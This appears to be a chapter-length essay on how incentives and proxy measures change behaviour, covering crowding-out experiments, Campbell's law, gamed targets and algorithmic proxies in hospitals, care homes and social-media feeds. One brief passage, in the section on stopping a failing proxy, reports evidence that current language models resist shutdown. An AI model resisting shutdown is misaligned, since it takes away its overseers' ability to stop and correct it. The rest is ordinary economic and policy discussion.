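The best-known experiment on crowding out took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late over 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of week 17. Averaging the figures for each centre gives these numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

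| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Many people conclude that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

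Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve a sense of duty. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding their child. When the centre announced a small fine, they learned that this was probably the worst they could expect, and they still knew it after the fine was removed. If so, the fine changed parents' beliefs about the centre and may not have changed how much they cared about the teachers.

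*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with data on each family. Late arrivals increased again, and this time they rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. If the fine had mainly destroyed a sense of duty, one might expect the most punctual families to change most, since they had the strongest sense of duty to lose. But families who are often late may also have jobs or journeys that make cheap extra time more useful.

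Other researchers found that lateness fell after a fine. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. According to Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The comparison is between two years in one town, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Deschamps and Pénin point to several differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents first, and explained the fine by describing the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. Before the fine, parents in Asnières were late for only about 0.6% of collections, compared with roughly 5% at the Haifa centres that introduced one. Asnières therefore had a stronger norm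 of punctuality, so lateness had more room to rise there if fines always destroyed that norm.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, asked people about the day-care situation in an online survey and ran a similar survey about income tax. Fines reduced the lateness and tax evasion people said they would commit, with very little sign of crowding out, and the effect disappeared when the fines were removed. The surveys meant they could ask people directly for their reasons, but what people say they would do about an imaginary day-care centre is weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did.

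### Control and effort

A boss who checks on workers may also discourage them. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, report an experiment in which one player (the agent) decides how much to give up for another (the principal). Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated a version in which the agent starts with 120 units and the principal receives two units for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can set a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set one.

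Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did described the minimum as a sign of distrust. In *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, most principals chose not to set one.

Control didn't always cost the principal money, because it affects selfish and generous people differently. Suppose one agent would freely give 40 units and another would give nothing. A minimum of 10 might offend the first, who then gives only 20, while the second gives 10, so the total falls from 40 to 30. A minimum of 25 would raise the total to at least 50. An agency with many devoted carers and a few careless ones could therefore lose by introducing weak checks for everyone.

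Ploner and Ziegelmeyer failed to replicate the finding. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012), a larger replication, repeated two versions of the experiment four times, with 476 participants in all. It largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but they were usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum. The original effect seems to be real, but it gives little support for a general rule that control backfires. The experiments were also brief laboratory games between strangers, who had no relationship that distrust could damage.

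### Rewards that do no harm, or help

Blood donation was the first important example of crowding out. In 1970, the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would weaken their wish to help. Some early studies found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, but larger payments increased it again.

Later evidence from real donations is more favourable to rewards. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, more valuable rewards increased them further, and the share of would-be donors who were ineligible did not rise. However, a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left nearby drives that offered no reward. An agency that tested a bonus in one office could similarly mistake carers who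 had moved from another office for newly motivated ones.

Blood donation is also a favourable case for payment, because safe blood benefits a patient equally whether the donor gave it out of kindness or for a gift card. The evening calls are different because their value to the client depends partly on why the carer makes them.

Rewards might even strengthen a motive, which economists call crowding in. Bruni, Pelligra and colleagues (2019), in *The Pied Piper*, tested this with 308 people in Cagliari and Cologne. In each group, ten "employees" spent four five-minute rounds moving sliders on a screen to the right position, and earned money for each one. In the two middle rounds, the three best performers also received either €10 or a university mug worth about €9. Some groups received these rewards privately, and others at a small ceremony. The last round had no extra reward. In the four main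 versions, employees placed this many sliders on average:

| Reward | First round | Last round with a reward | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money, in private | 42.7 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
| Money, in public | 42.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Mug, in private | 45.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Mug, in public | 43.3 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

Bruni and colleagues conclude that prizes crowd in motivation and money doesn't, because performance rose after they withdrew the mugs. But publicity seems to have mattered at least as much. From the first round to the last, performance rose by 48% with public money and 51% with public mugs, compared with 31% and 35% in private. People also get better at moving sliders with practice, and Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without rewards to measure this effect, so the differences between groups are more informative than the increases themselves. The experiment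 also differs from friendship or care because everyone earned money for every slider throughout.

### What seems to decide the direction

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). Crowding out was common, and crowding in occurred less often. They suggest that people can infer something from an incentive about whoever introduced it, or about what behaviour suits the situation. They suggest it can also make people feel controlled, or affect how they acquire new preferences over time.

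The first of these fits both the agents who saw a minimum as a sign of distrust and the parents who learned that their day-care centre was lenient. It could also explain why Asnières had more success with a fine it had discussed with parents. If an agency introduces a check on carers without explaining it, the carers have to guess what the agency thinks of them.

The size of a reward can also matter. Deschamps and Pénin mention another field experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, on children collecting for charity, whose lesson was "pay enough or don't pay at all". Suppose carers make 20 calls a week unpaid, any payment removes the motive for 8 of them, and each dollar paid per call adds 4. A payment of $1 then leads to 16 calls, $2 to 20 and $3 to 24. Testing only $1 would make payment seem to backfire, even though $3 increases the number of calls. But if clients value the carers' reasons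 for calling, 24 paid calls could still be worth less to them than 20 unpaid ones.

The form of the reward also matters. Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers became 25% more productive after being given a bottle worth €7, but didn't respond to €7 in cash. They also describe a study of a town's blood donors, who gave more in response to medals only when the newspaper announced the awards and a public ceremony took place.

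Publicity can have the opposite effect when the reward is money and the work helps others. In a randomised experiment with Italian nurses, *Performance‐Related Pay and the Crowding Out of Motivation in the Public Sector* found that performance pay worked better when it was kept secret. The difference was greater for nurses who met someone who had benefited from their work. A symbolic reward did not crowd out motivation. Public pay probably worked less well because it made nurses look as if they were working for the money. People don't admire someone for moving sliders unpaid, which may be why public money did no harm in Cagliari and Cologne.

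These patterns come mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in country, task and participants. Bruni and colleagues ran six versions of their experiment, and estimate that testing every combination of the features they distinguish would have taken about 24. An agency can use the patterns to design a reward, but it shouldn't rely on them to predict the result.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes another way measurement can change a value. Value capture occurs when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their thinking. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or starts an academic career out of curiosity and ends up chasing citations.

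Nguyen thinks numbers have this effect because their clarity makes it easier to decide what to do and to justify it to others. A carer who believes that a client needed company may find this hard to explain to her manager, but she can easily report that she made 12 calls. Nguyen's main objection is that captured people hand over part of the work of deciding what to care about. People normally adjust their values as they learn from experience, such as when they notice that a kind of exercise makes them miserable. An institution designs its measure for many people at once, so someone who adopts it as a value can't adjust it in this way. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen develops these ideas and asks why scores can be a pleasure in games but so harmful in institutions. One difference is that a player can usually drop a game's goal when the game ends.

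One objection is that a simple measure sometimes improves people's values. Someone with a vague wish to be healthy may do nothing until they have a step count to aim for. People can also adopt a measure after careful thought, and some standards need to be the same for everyone. For example, a carer who insisted on her own idea of a safe dose would be dangerous. The argument is strongest for values that ought to vary between people, which probably include what counts as good company for a particular client.

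The experiments on crowding out neither prove nor refute Nguyen's argument, because they mostly measure how much people do over minutes or weeks, while Nguyen is concerned with what people care about and who decides it. A carer whose values have been captured might make more calls than ever and sincerely want a high count, so she would show no loss of motivation. If she kept calling after the bonus ended, an experimenter could mistake this for crowding in.

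### A trial that ends with removal

An agency can test a measure or a bonus before putting it into a roster model. The Haifa experiment suggests a design:

1. Record what carers do, and what clients think of it, for several weeks before announcing anything.
2. Choose some offices at random to introduce the measure, others to introduce the measure with a bonus, and others to change nothing.
3. Continue until the results settle.
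4. Withdraw the measure and the bonus, and keep recording.

Including offices that use the measure without a bonus shows whether measuring alone has an effect. Whole offices should take part together, because carers in the same office will talk about who gets a bonus.

The Haifa data show why the trial needs time and a comparison group. In the first week of the fine, average late arrivals per centre fell from 8.0 to 6.5 in the centres with the fine, but they also fell from 10.0 to 6.8 in the centres without it. A manager who looked only at the first group that week would have thought the fine was working. Over the next three weeks, that group's average rose to 11.3, 14.2 and then 17.2.

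A trial like this can be small if the effect is large. All six centres with the fine had more late arrivals in the last four weeks than in the first four, and none of the four centres without it did. There are 210 ways to choose six centres from ten, so if the fine had made no difference, the chance of the six largest increases all being in the centres with the fine would have been 1 in 210. An agency would need more offices to detect a smaller effect.

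It also needs evidence about the value that doesn't come from the measure being tested. If the agency pays for calls, the number of calls can't show whether they still mean anything to clients. It could ask clients whether they think their carer cares what happens to them, and promise not to use the answers to pay or rank anyone.

The number of calls the carers make after the bonus ends helps to explain the result. If they return to their original 20 calls a week, the bonus probably added a reason to call without weakening the old one. If they make only 12, they have probably lost some of their earlier motive. If they keep making 40, they may have formed a habit, come to enjoy the calls or adopted the count as a goal.

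A trial can also test particular explanations. To find out whether the Haifa parents responded to information, a day-care centre could announce that it would never exclude a child for occasional lateness, without introducing a fine. If late arrivals rose as much as they did with the fine, we would have little need to suppose that the fine weakened anyone's sense of duty.

A trial can do lasting harm. In Haifa, late arrivals were still high four weeks after the fine ended. An agency should start with only a few offices and avoid testing a bonus on relationships that clients would find hard to replace.

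If clients' answers get worse only in the offices with a bonus, the agency can keep counting calls for planning and stop paying for them. If they also get worse in offices that count calls without paying for them, the modeller shouldn't use records from before the count to predict the value of calls after it. To check for value capture, the agency could ask carers what they would do for a client who dislikes the telephone. A carer who would still ring that client every evening is probably thinking about the count.

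## Recognising a failing proxy in use and deciding when to stop

A trial of the measure needs some offices that don't use it, for comparison. Once every office uses it, managers have to judge from ordinary records whether it still tracks the value it stands for.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Two of Campbell's examples come from policing. Police in Washington, under pressure to reduce serious crime, recorded more stolen goods as worth less than $50, which kept those thefts out of the count. Elsewhere, detectives who wanted to solve more burglaries offered lenient treatment to burglars who confessed to many, including some they hadn't committed. This harmed the detectives'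 work as well as the statistic, because the real burglars stayed free.

### A proxy that passed its own tests

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. They find these patients with commercial software that scores everyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used program at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest need, and the program predicted how much each person's care would cost the following year. This seems reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

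The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But patients with the same score weren't equally ill. At the score that automatically identified someone for the extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poor transport, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

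To estimate the size of the bias, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could match this, because the simulation used information about patients' later health. So they also trained three new programs on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

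| What the program predicted | Black patients in the top group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other figures changed much less. The program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to an index of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

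Outside researchers found the failure because they had the program's inputs, scores and target, as well as patients' diagnoses and test results. Doctors could choose whom to enrol, but their choices had corrected only a little of it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

Comparing groups with equal scores can reveal a proxy that is unfair between them, but it misses failures that affect everyone equally. The comparison also needs a measure that is independent of the proxy. A count of diagnoses is not fully independent, because people who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure and blood tests, and found the same pattern.

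Adding more information about each patient doesn't necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and examines which facts about patients a program should use when its target is a proxy. If people who live near a hospital use more care but are no sicker than others, adding their addresses improves the prediction of cost but worsens the ranking by need. Checking for a bad target can take little data, however. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a method called AEquity detected the problem with cost from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

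A home-care agency could make a similar comparison with its trust questionnaire. If clients who speak little English ask for a new carer more often than other clients with the same score, the score probably means something different for them.

### Results that bunch at a threshold

In 2000, the British government promised that by the end of 2004 nobody in England would spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. It later required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within that time, and lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. The share of patients who left the department within four hours was a proxy for prompt and effective emergency care.

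Hospital records soon showed a spike in departures just before the four-hour limit. Suppose about 50 patients would normally leave a group of departments in each ten-minute interval. If 150 leave between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours, and only 20 in each of the next few intervals, staff have almost certainly moved some recorded departures to before the limit. But they could have done this by treating patients sooner, admitting people who didn't need a bed or typing in a false time.

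Some hospitals gamed the four-hour waiting target. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), describe departments that brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured waits. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of dealing with them within four hours. However, Steven Kelman and John Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), found large improvements in waiting times in hospital data and none of the several harmful side effects they tested for.

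The best evidence on patients' health comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye. They used waits well away from the four-hour target to estimate how waits would have been distributed without it, then compared this estimate with the actual distribution. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people, which suggests that some admissions happened because of the time limit. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by 14%. The way this effect varied with how ill patients were and how crowded the hospital was suggested that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives.

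These estimates depend on the assumption that, without the target, waits and deaths would have followed a smooth pattern around four hours. Still, deaths are a good independent measure here, because they weren't part of the target and hospitals can't easily misreport them. The case shows that a proxy can do a lot of good overall even when people game it.

Bunching therefore proves that people are responding to a threshold, and it helps investigators decide which records to examine, but it doesn't prove that the response is dishonest or harmful. A lack of bunching doesn't rule out false records either. Carers paid per visit, for example, have no threshold to reach, so they could falsify visits without producing a spike.

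### Work that the target does not count

Australia sets care homes a target for minutes of care. In 2021, a royal commission into aged care recommended a minimum of 200 minutes per resident per day, rising to 215, according to the Australian Government's *Supplementary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022). The commission wanted better and safer care, for which the minutes are a proxy. Only time from nurses, nursing assistants and personal care workers counts, which excludes physiotherapists, other allied health staff, and lifestyle officers, who organise activities.

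The average care time that counts towards homes' targets rose from about 210 minutes in July to September 2024 to 221 in January to March 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Care minutes in residential aged care in January* (2026). The average target in that last quarter was about 216 minutes, so the sector as a whole exceeded it. But the department's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot* (2026) reports that only 70.3% of homes met their own target for total minutes, and 63.6% met both that target and the one for registered nurses. For-profit homes averaged 218.0 minutes against a target of 218.5, but this close match can't show whether homes bunched around their targets, because some could be far above and others far below.

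Critics expected the uncounted work to shrink. Gibson and Isbel (2024), in *Reform and reverberation*, argued that requiring nursing and personal care minutes, but no allied health minutes, gives homes a reason to cut allied health. In July 2024, Australia's nursing union, the ANMF (2024), condemned homes that had reportedly reclassified lifestyle staff as personal care assistants or cut them altogether. More recent figures point the other way. These are median minutes per resident per day:

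| Staff | Nine months to March 2025 | Nine months to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered nurses | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| Enrolled nurses | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Personal care workers and nursing assistants | 160.9 | 163.8 |
| Allied health staff | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Lifestyle and activities staff | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The critics could still be right about what happened earlier, because homes already had minute targets in the first of these periods. Changes in recording also make the figures hard to interpret. If a home starts recording a lifestyle officer as a personal care assistant, her minutes move from one row to another, even if she still runs the same singing group. The government also changed the definition of care minutes in February 2025, and the trade publication HelloCare (2025) warned that this would discourage hybrid roles, in which one worker provides several kinds of support.

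Uncounted work can also recover because somebody starts counting it. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Expanding the National Aged Care Mandatory Quality Indicator Program* (2024) describes the development of new indicators for enrolled nurses, allied health professionals and lifestyle officers. Homes began reporting on them in April 2025 (InSight+, 2025). Reporting may have led homes to provide more of this work, or only to record it more carefully.

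A fall in work that a target doesn't count would show that the target had shifted effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but not that residents were worse off. They might gain more from ten extra minutes with a nurse than they lose from two fewer with a physiotherapist. The fall is also visible only if somebody records that work. The Australian reports count minutes of physiotherapy, but they can't show whether carers still sit down to talk while helping someone dress.

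According to the Australian Government's *Impact Analysis* (2025), the government decided to link funding to care minutes for most aged care homes in large cities from October 2025. It added checks because homes might misreport their minutes. The department's *Care time reporting assessments for residential aged care* test whether reports are accurate. They can catch a false timesheet, but care can be hurried or unkind even when its minutes are recorded accurately.

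The Australian National Audit Office found the design and early implementation of the minimum minutes "largely effective", and made recommendations about evaluating the programme and monitoring its impact. The government planned to evaluate both the minutes and a separate rule requiring a registered nurse on site at all times. Until someone compares minutes with how residents fare, the official figures show mainly that homes are supplying more staff time. HelloCare (2026) nevertheless reported that "care quality also improved", citing the increase in minutes and compliance as its evidence.

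### A feed that rewarded arguments

Facebook's attempt to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" shows how a proxy can rise while other measures get worse. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour posts that helped people connect with friends and family. The company said it cared about users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site.

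According to documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, the proxy gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. It also gave more weight to interactions between people who were close. A post that started a furious argument could therefore score far higher than one that many people enjoyed but few commented on.

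Facebook's own researchers found that false, hostile and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. The company responded to the reporting by saying that political division existed long before its ranking change. That is true, but the parties' accounts are still useful evidence because they describe how the change altered what they wrote. They illustrate the second half of Campbell's law, that using a measure to make decisions distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

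Facebook also had a more independent measure. It asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad. A survey like this can show that popularity no longer matches users' judgement. It can't prove that the 2018 change was the cause, because the survey was done after the change and had no comparison with a feed that had kept the old ranking. Users can also be wrong about what is good for the world, or may answer "bad for the world" about news they dislike.

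In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for its users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry political posts and posts hostile to the other side, but users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced this hostility. It may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with, which would be a weakness of the new proxy.

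In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. After ten days, volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the difference is good evidence of an effect, though a small one over a short period. The researchers tested one value of their own choosing, and people who care more about hearing uncomfortable opinions might want a different ranking.

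### How common the mismatch is

Four systems can't show how often proxies go wrong, especially since people write about failures more often than successes. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) looked more systematically at one kind of program, which uses machine learning to predict a person's future and help someone make a decision about that person. They call this predictive optimisation. For example, a program might predict whether a defendant will commit a crime, to help a judge decide whether to release him before trial.

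They collected 387 reports, articles and web pages. Their sources included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a machine-learning conference, and data-science competitions with prizes above $50,000. They identified 47 possible applications from this material and chose eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. They checked these eight for seven problems and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every application.

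One of the seven is the mismatch between what a program predicts and what its users want to know. A court cares about crime but can observe only arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. A child-protection agency cares about mistreatment, but its program predicts whether a child will go into foster care. An employer wants good staff, but a program may predict sales, which don't show who helps colleagues. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of a mismatch in three of the eight applications and partial evidence in the other five, where "partial" can mean evidence about a closely related program or the researchers' own analysis.

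The review concludes that developers should have to justify such programs before using them, and that critics shouldn't have to prove harm each time. Its evidence supports this for decisions as serious as detention. It is weaker evidence about how common failure is, because critics are most likely to have investigated well-documented and consequential programs. The list of problems was also developed while the cases were being selected, so the cases do not independently test it.

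Wang and colleagues argue that redesign can't easily remove these problems. The hospital program is a partial counterexample, since changing its target removed most of the measured bias. Wang and colleagues could reply that chronic conditions are still a proxy for need, and need is a proxy for how much someone would benefit from extra help. A patient with five untreatable conditions might benefit less than one with two treatable ones.

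### Changing the proxy

If a proxy works well only for a while, people could replace it when it starts to fail. Neth considers a precise version of this idea from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. It uses the sensitivity of each feature, which is how much value a little more of that feature adds relative to the resources it uses.

Suppose the next hour of a home-care agency's staff time would add 6 units of value in conversation with clients, 3 in extra visits and 1 in paperwork. The agency should move hours from paperwork to conversation and keep visits fixed. Each further hour of conversation adds less value. Once it would add less than another hour of visits, the agency should change its proxy and move hours to visits from the activity where an hour adds least. It repeats this until another hour would add the same value in every activity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads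 to the best feasible state, provided the condition Neth calls Compactness holds.

The agency would have to be able to measure every feature, since any of them may enter the proxy at some point. It would also have to know each feature's sensitivity in each state, which requires measuring true value, and hold all the other features still, including those it finds hard to observe. Neth's main objection is that anyone who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. His doubts about Compactness also apply here.

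He still accepts that changing a proxy sometimes helps, and the deployed systems are evidence that it can. The hospital program's manufacturer needed only an independent measure of illness and evidence that the new target reduced the gap. It didn't know the sensitivity of every feature. Facebook made a similar repair in 2020 when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and their activity on the site didn't fall. In both cases, people knew which part of the proxy was causing trouble.

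From 2019, England's health service tested average waiting time as a replacement for the four-hour target at 14 groups of hospitals. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, treating them sooner doesn't improve a hospital's result on the four-hour target, but it does lower the average wait. However, an average can look good when many people with sprained ankles leave quickly and a few very ill people wait all night. The health service eventually kept the four-hour measure.

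Using several proxies can also help, but Neth points out that they can all miss a feature nobody knows how to measure. Replacing a proxy breaks the series of figures that might reveal failure. In October 2024, Australia raised its minutes targets and began to count some enrolled nurses' time towards the target for registered nurses, so the shares of homes meeting the targets before and after that date aren't comparable. An agency that changes its measure should keep collecting the old one alongside the new one for a while.

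### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's other remedy, which he calls "chill optimization", is to construct the best proxy one can, maximise it until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. This is less demanding because people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse overall, without measuring true value or any feature's sensitivity.

Stopping early can work very well. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, stopping when revenue and engagement have reached 5 each gives the highest possible true utility, 20, even though the proxy ignores half the features. This isn't guaranteed in other cases, because optimising the proxy might make things worse from the first step or never reach the best state.

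Harm may also become visible late, because a decline that starts slowly can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation until it is steep. If the website's designers noticed the decline only when revenue and engagement had reached 6 each, true utility would be 19.5, so the delay would do little harm. If they noticed at 7, true utility would be 16, and they would have lost everything they had gained.

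Neth also points out that true value can fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Clients' trust might drop because a newspaper reported abuse at another agency, while the proxy was doing some good. Stopping would then make things worse. A popular new manager might also raise trust and so hide the damage from a bad bonus. To separate these causes, an agency could suspend the proxy in a few offices chosen at random and compare them with the rest.

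People may also keep using a proxy they know is failing. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons for this but leaves them out of his model. Facebook trained a program to recognise posts that users would call bad for the world, and tested showing those posts less often. The feed improved by that measure, but people opened the site less, and the company then chose a weaker version. By contrast, the healthcare software company Epic withdrew its general-purpose tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after bad results became public. Wang and colleagues report that Epic had claimed accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and that independent researchers measured 0.63.

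Stopping an AI system means switching it off, which works only if the system allows it. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks ensuring that AI systems can be switched off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

Stopping also requires a replacement for the proxy. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election, they saw less uncivil material on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources on both sites. Their political attitudes barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler replacements for programs that predict individuals' futures, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or broad categories that the public can debate. American states used categories to distribute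 the first COVID-19 vaccines, giving priority to groups such as health workers and older people. People could understand these rules, object to them and plan around them.

A home-care agency could ask a sample of clients each month whether they think their carer cares what happens to them, and decide in advance to stop paying for evening calls if the answers are significantly worse than before. If each month's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces that chance to less than 3%, but lets any real harm continue for at least another month. That delay may be acceptable for a small decline in an average, but if a client reports that she is afraid of her carer, the agency should change that assignment the same day.

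## Judging whether a model was chosen because it can be optimised

An agency that replaces a failing proxy usually keeps the same kind of model and puts a different number into it, even though its problems may have begun with the choice of model. Carissimo and Korecki suspect that people who want to optimise come to prefer models that allow it, which may be one reason economists like quantitative models so much. They cite three economists in support but don't discuss their work.

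Applied to values such as trust, the suspicion combines three claims:

1. Modellers choose some models for their optimisability, which is how readily a model allows people to compute a best state.
2. To keep a model optimisable, they leave out values that would make it hard to solve.
3. They, or the people who use the model later, forget what is missing.

Suppose an agency has 30 carers and wants to give each of its 30 clients a main carer. If the value of a pairing depends only on that carer and that client, the agency needs 900 scores, and a laptop can find the best assignment almost instantly. But clients may also be better off if the carers of neighbouring clients get on, because those carers cover for each other. The agency then has to score pairs of pairings. This is a quadratic assignment problem, and no known method solves every case quickly. In 2000, a team including Kurt Anstreicher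 needed about a week on hundreds of computers to solve a well-known test case of this size.

A value can be easy to measure and still make a model hard to optimise. For example, carers could easily rate how well they get on with each other from 1 to 5, but including these ratings can make the model hard to optimise, which gives the modeller a practical reason to ignore them. People can also like quantitative models without wanting to optimise. Weather forecasters, for example, use them to make predictions.

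### Utility and energy

In *More Heat than Light*, Mirowski argues that the founders of modern economics copied their theory of value from the physics of energy. In mechanics, potential energy gives every position a number, and the force on an object depends on how steeply that number changes. In economics, utility gives every combination of goods a number. A shopper who has spent her budget as well as possible can't gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. So if one more apple would add twice as much utility as one more orange, and she buys both, the apple must cost twice as much. Prices then correspond to forces, and utility to energy.

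There is plenty of evidence that the founders had physics in mind. *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics* (Palacio-Vera, 2025) describes how William Stanley Jevons compared the laws of exchange to the equilibrium of a lever. *The Relation of Neoclassical Economics to other Disciplines* (Drakopoulos, 2021) adds that Francis Edgeworth thought pleasure accompanied energy, and that Irving Fisher built a hydraulic machine with pumps and levers to show how prices settle. Fisher's 1892 thesis also matched economic terms to physical ones, pairing an individual with a particle, marginal utility with force, and utility with energy.

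Mirowski's critics mostly dispute what follows from this. *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory* (2009) accepts that Jevons, Léon Walras, Vilfredo Pareto and Fisher all mentioned the analogy, but points out that Mirowski goes beyond their statements when he treats the theory as purely a transposition of 1860s physics. Walker (1991), in *Economics as Social Physics*, finds Mirowski's theses untenable and says the theory has many features Mirowski doesn't mention. Anderson, a physicist, thought the scholarship suffered from "excessively emotional rhetoric", and would have said more about the danger of basing public policy on a flawed theory.

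One of Mirowski's objections is that energy is conserved and utility isn't. A pendulum gains speed as it loses height, so its total energy stays the same, but no such total stays constant in a shopping trip. This makes the analogy between energy and utility imperfect, but it doesn't show that maximising utility is a mistake, because an agency can pick the best of three rosters whether or not any quantity is conserved.

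Mirowski also argues that the theory forces prices to behave like a conservative force, which is the slope of some potential energy. For that to hold, a little more of good y would have to change the price of x exactly as much as a little more of x changes the price of y. But the theory only requires the prices a shopper faces to be proportional to the slopes of her utility function. Suppose her utility is ln x + y and she has one unit of money to spend. She buys the amounts x and y when their prices are 1 ÷ (x(1 + y)) and 1 ÷ (1 + y). More y lowers the price of x, but more x leaves the price of y unchanged, so the condition fails even though she is maximising utility.

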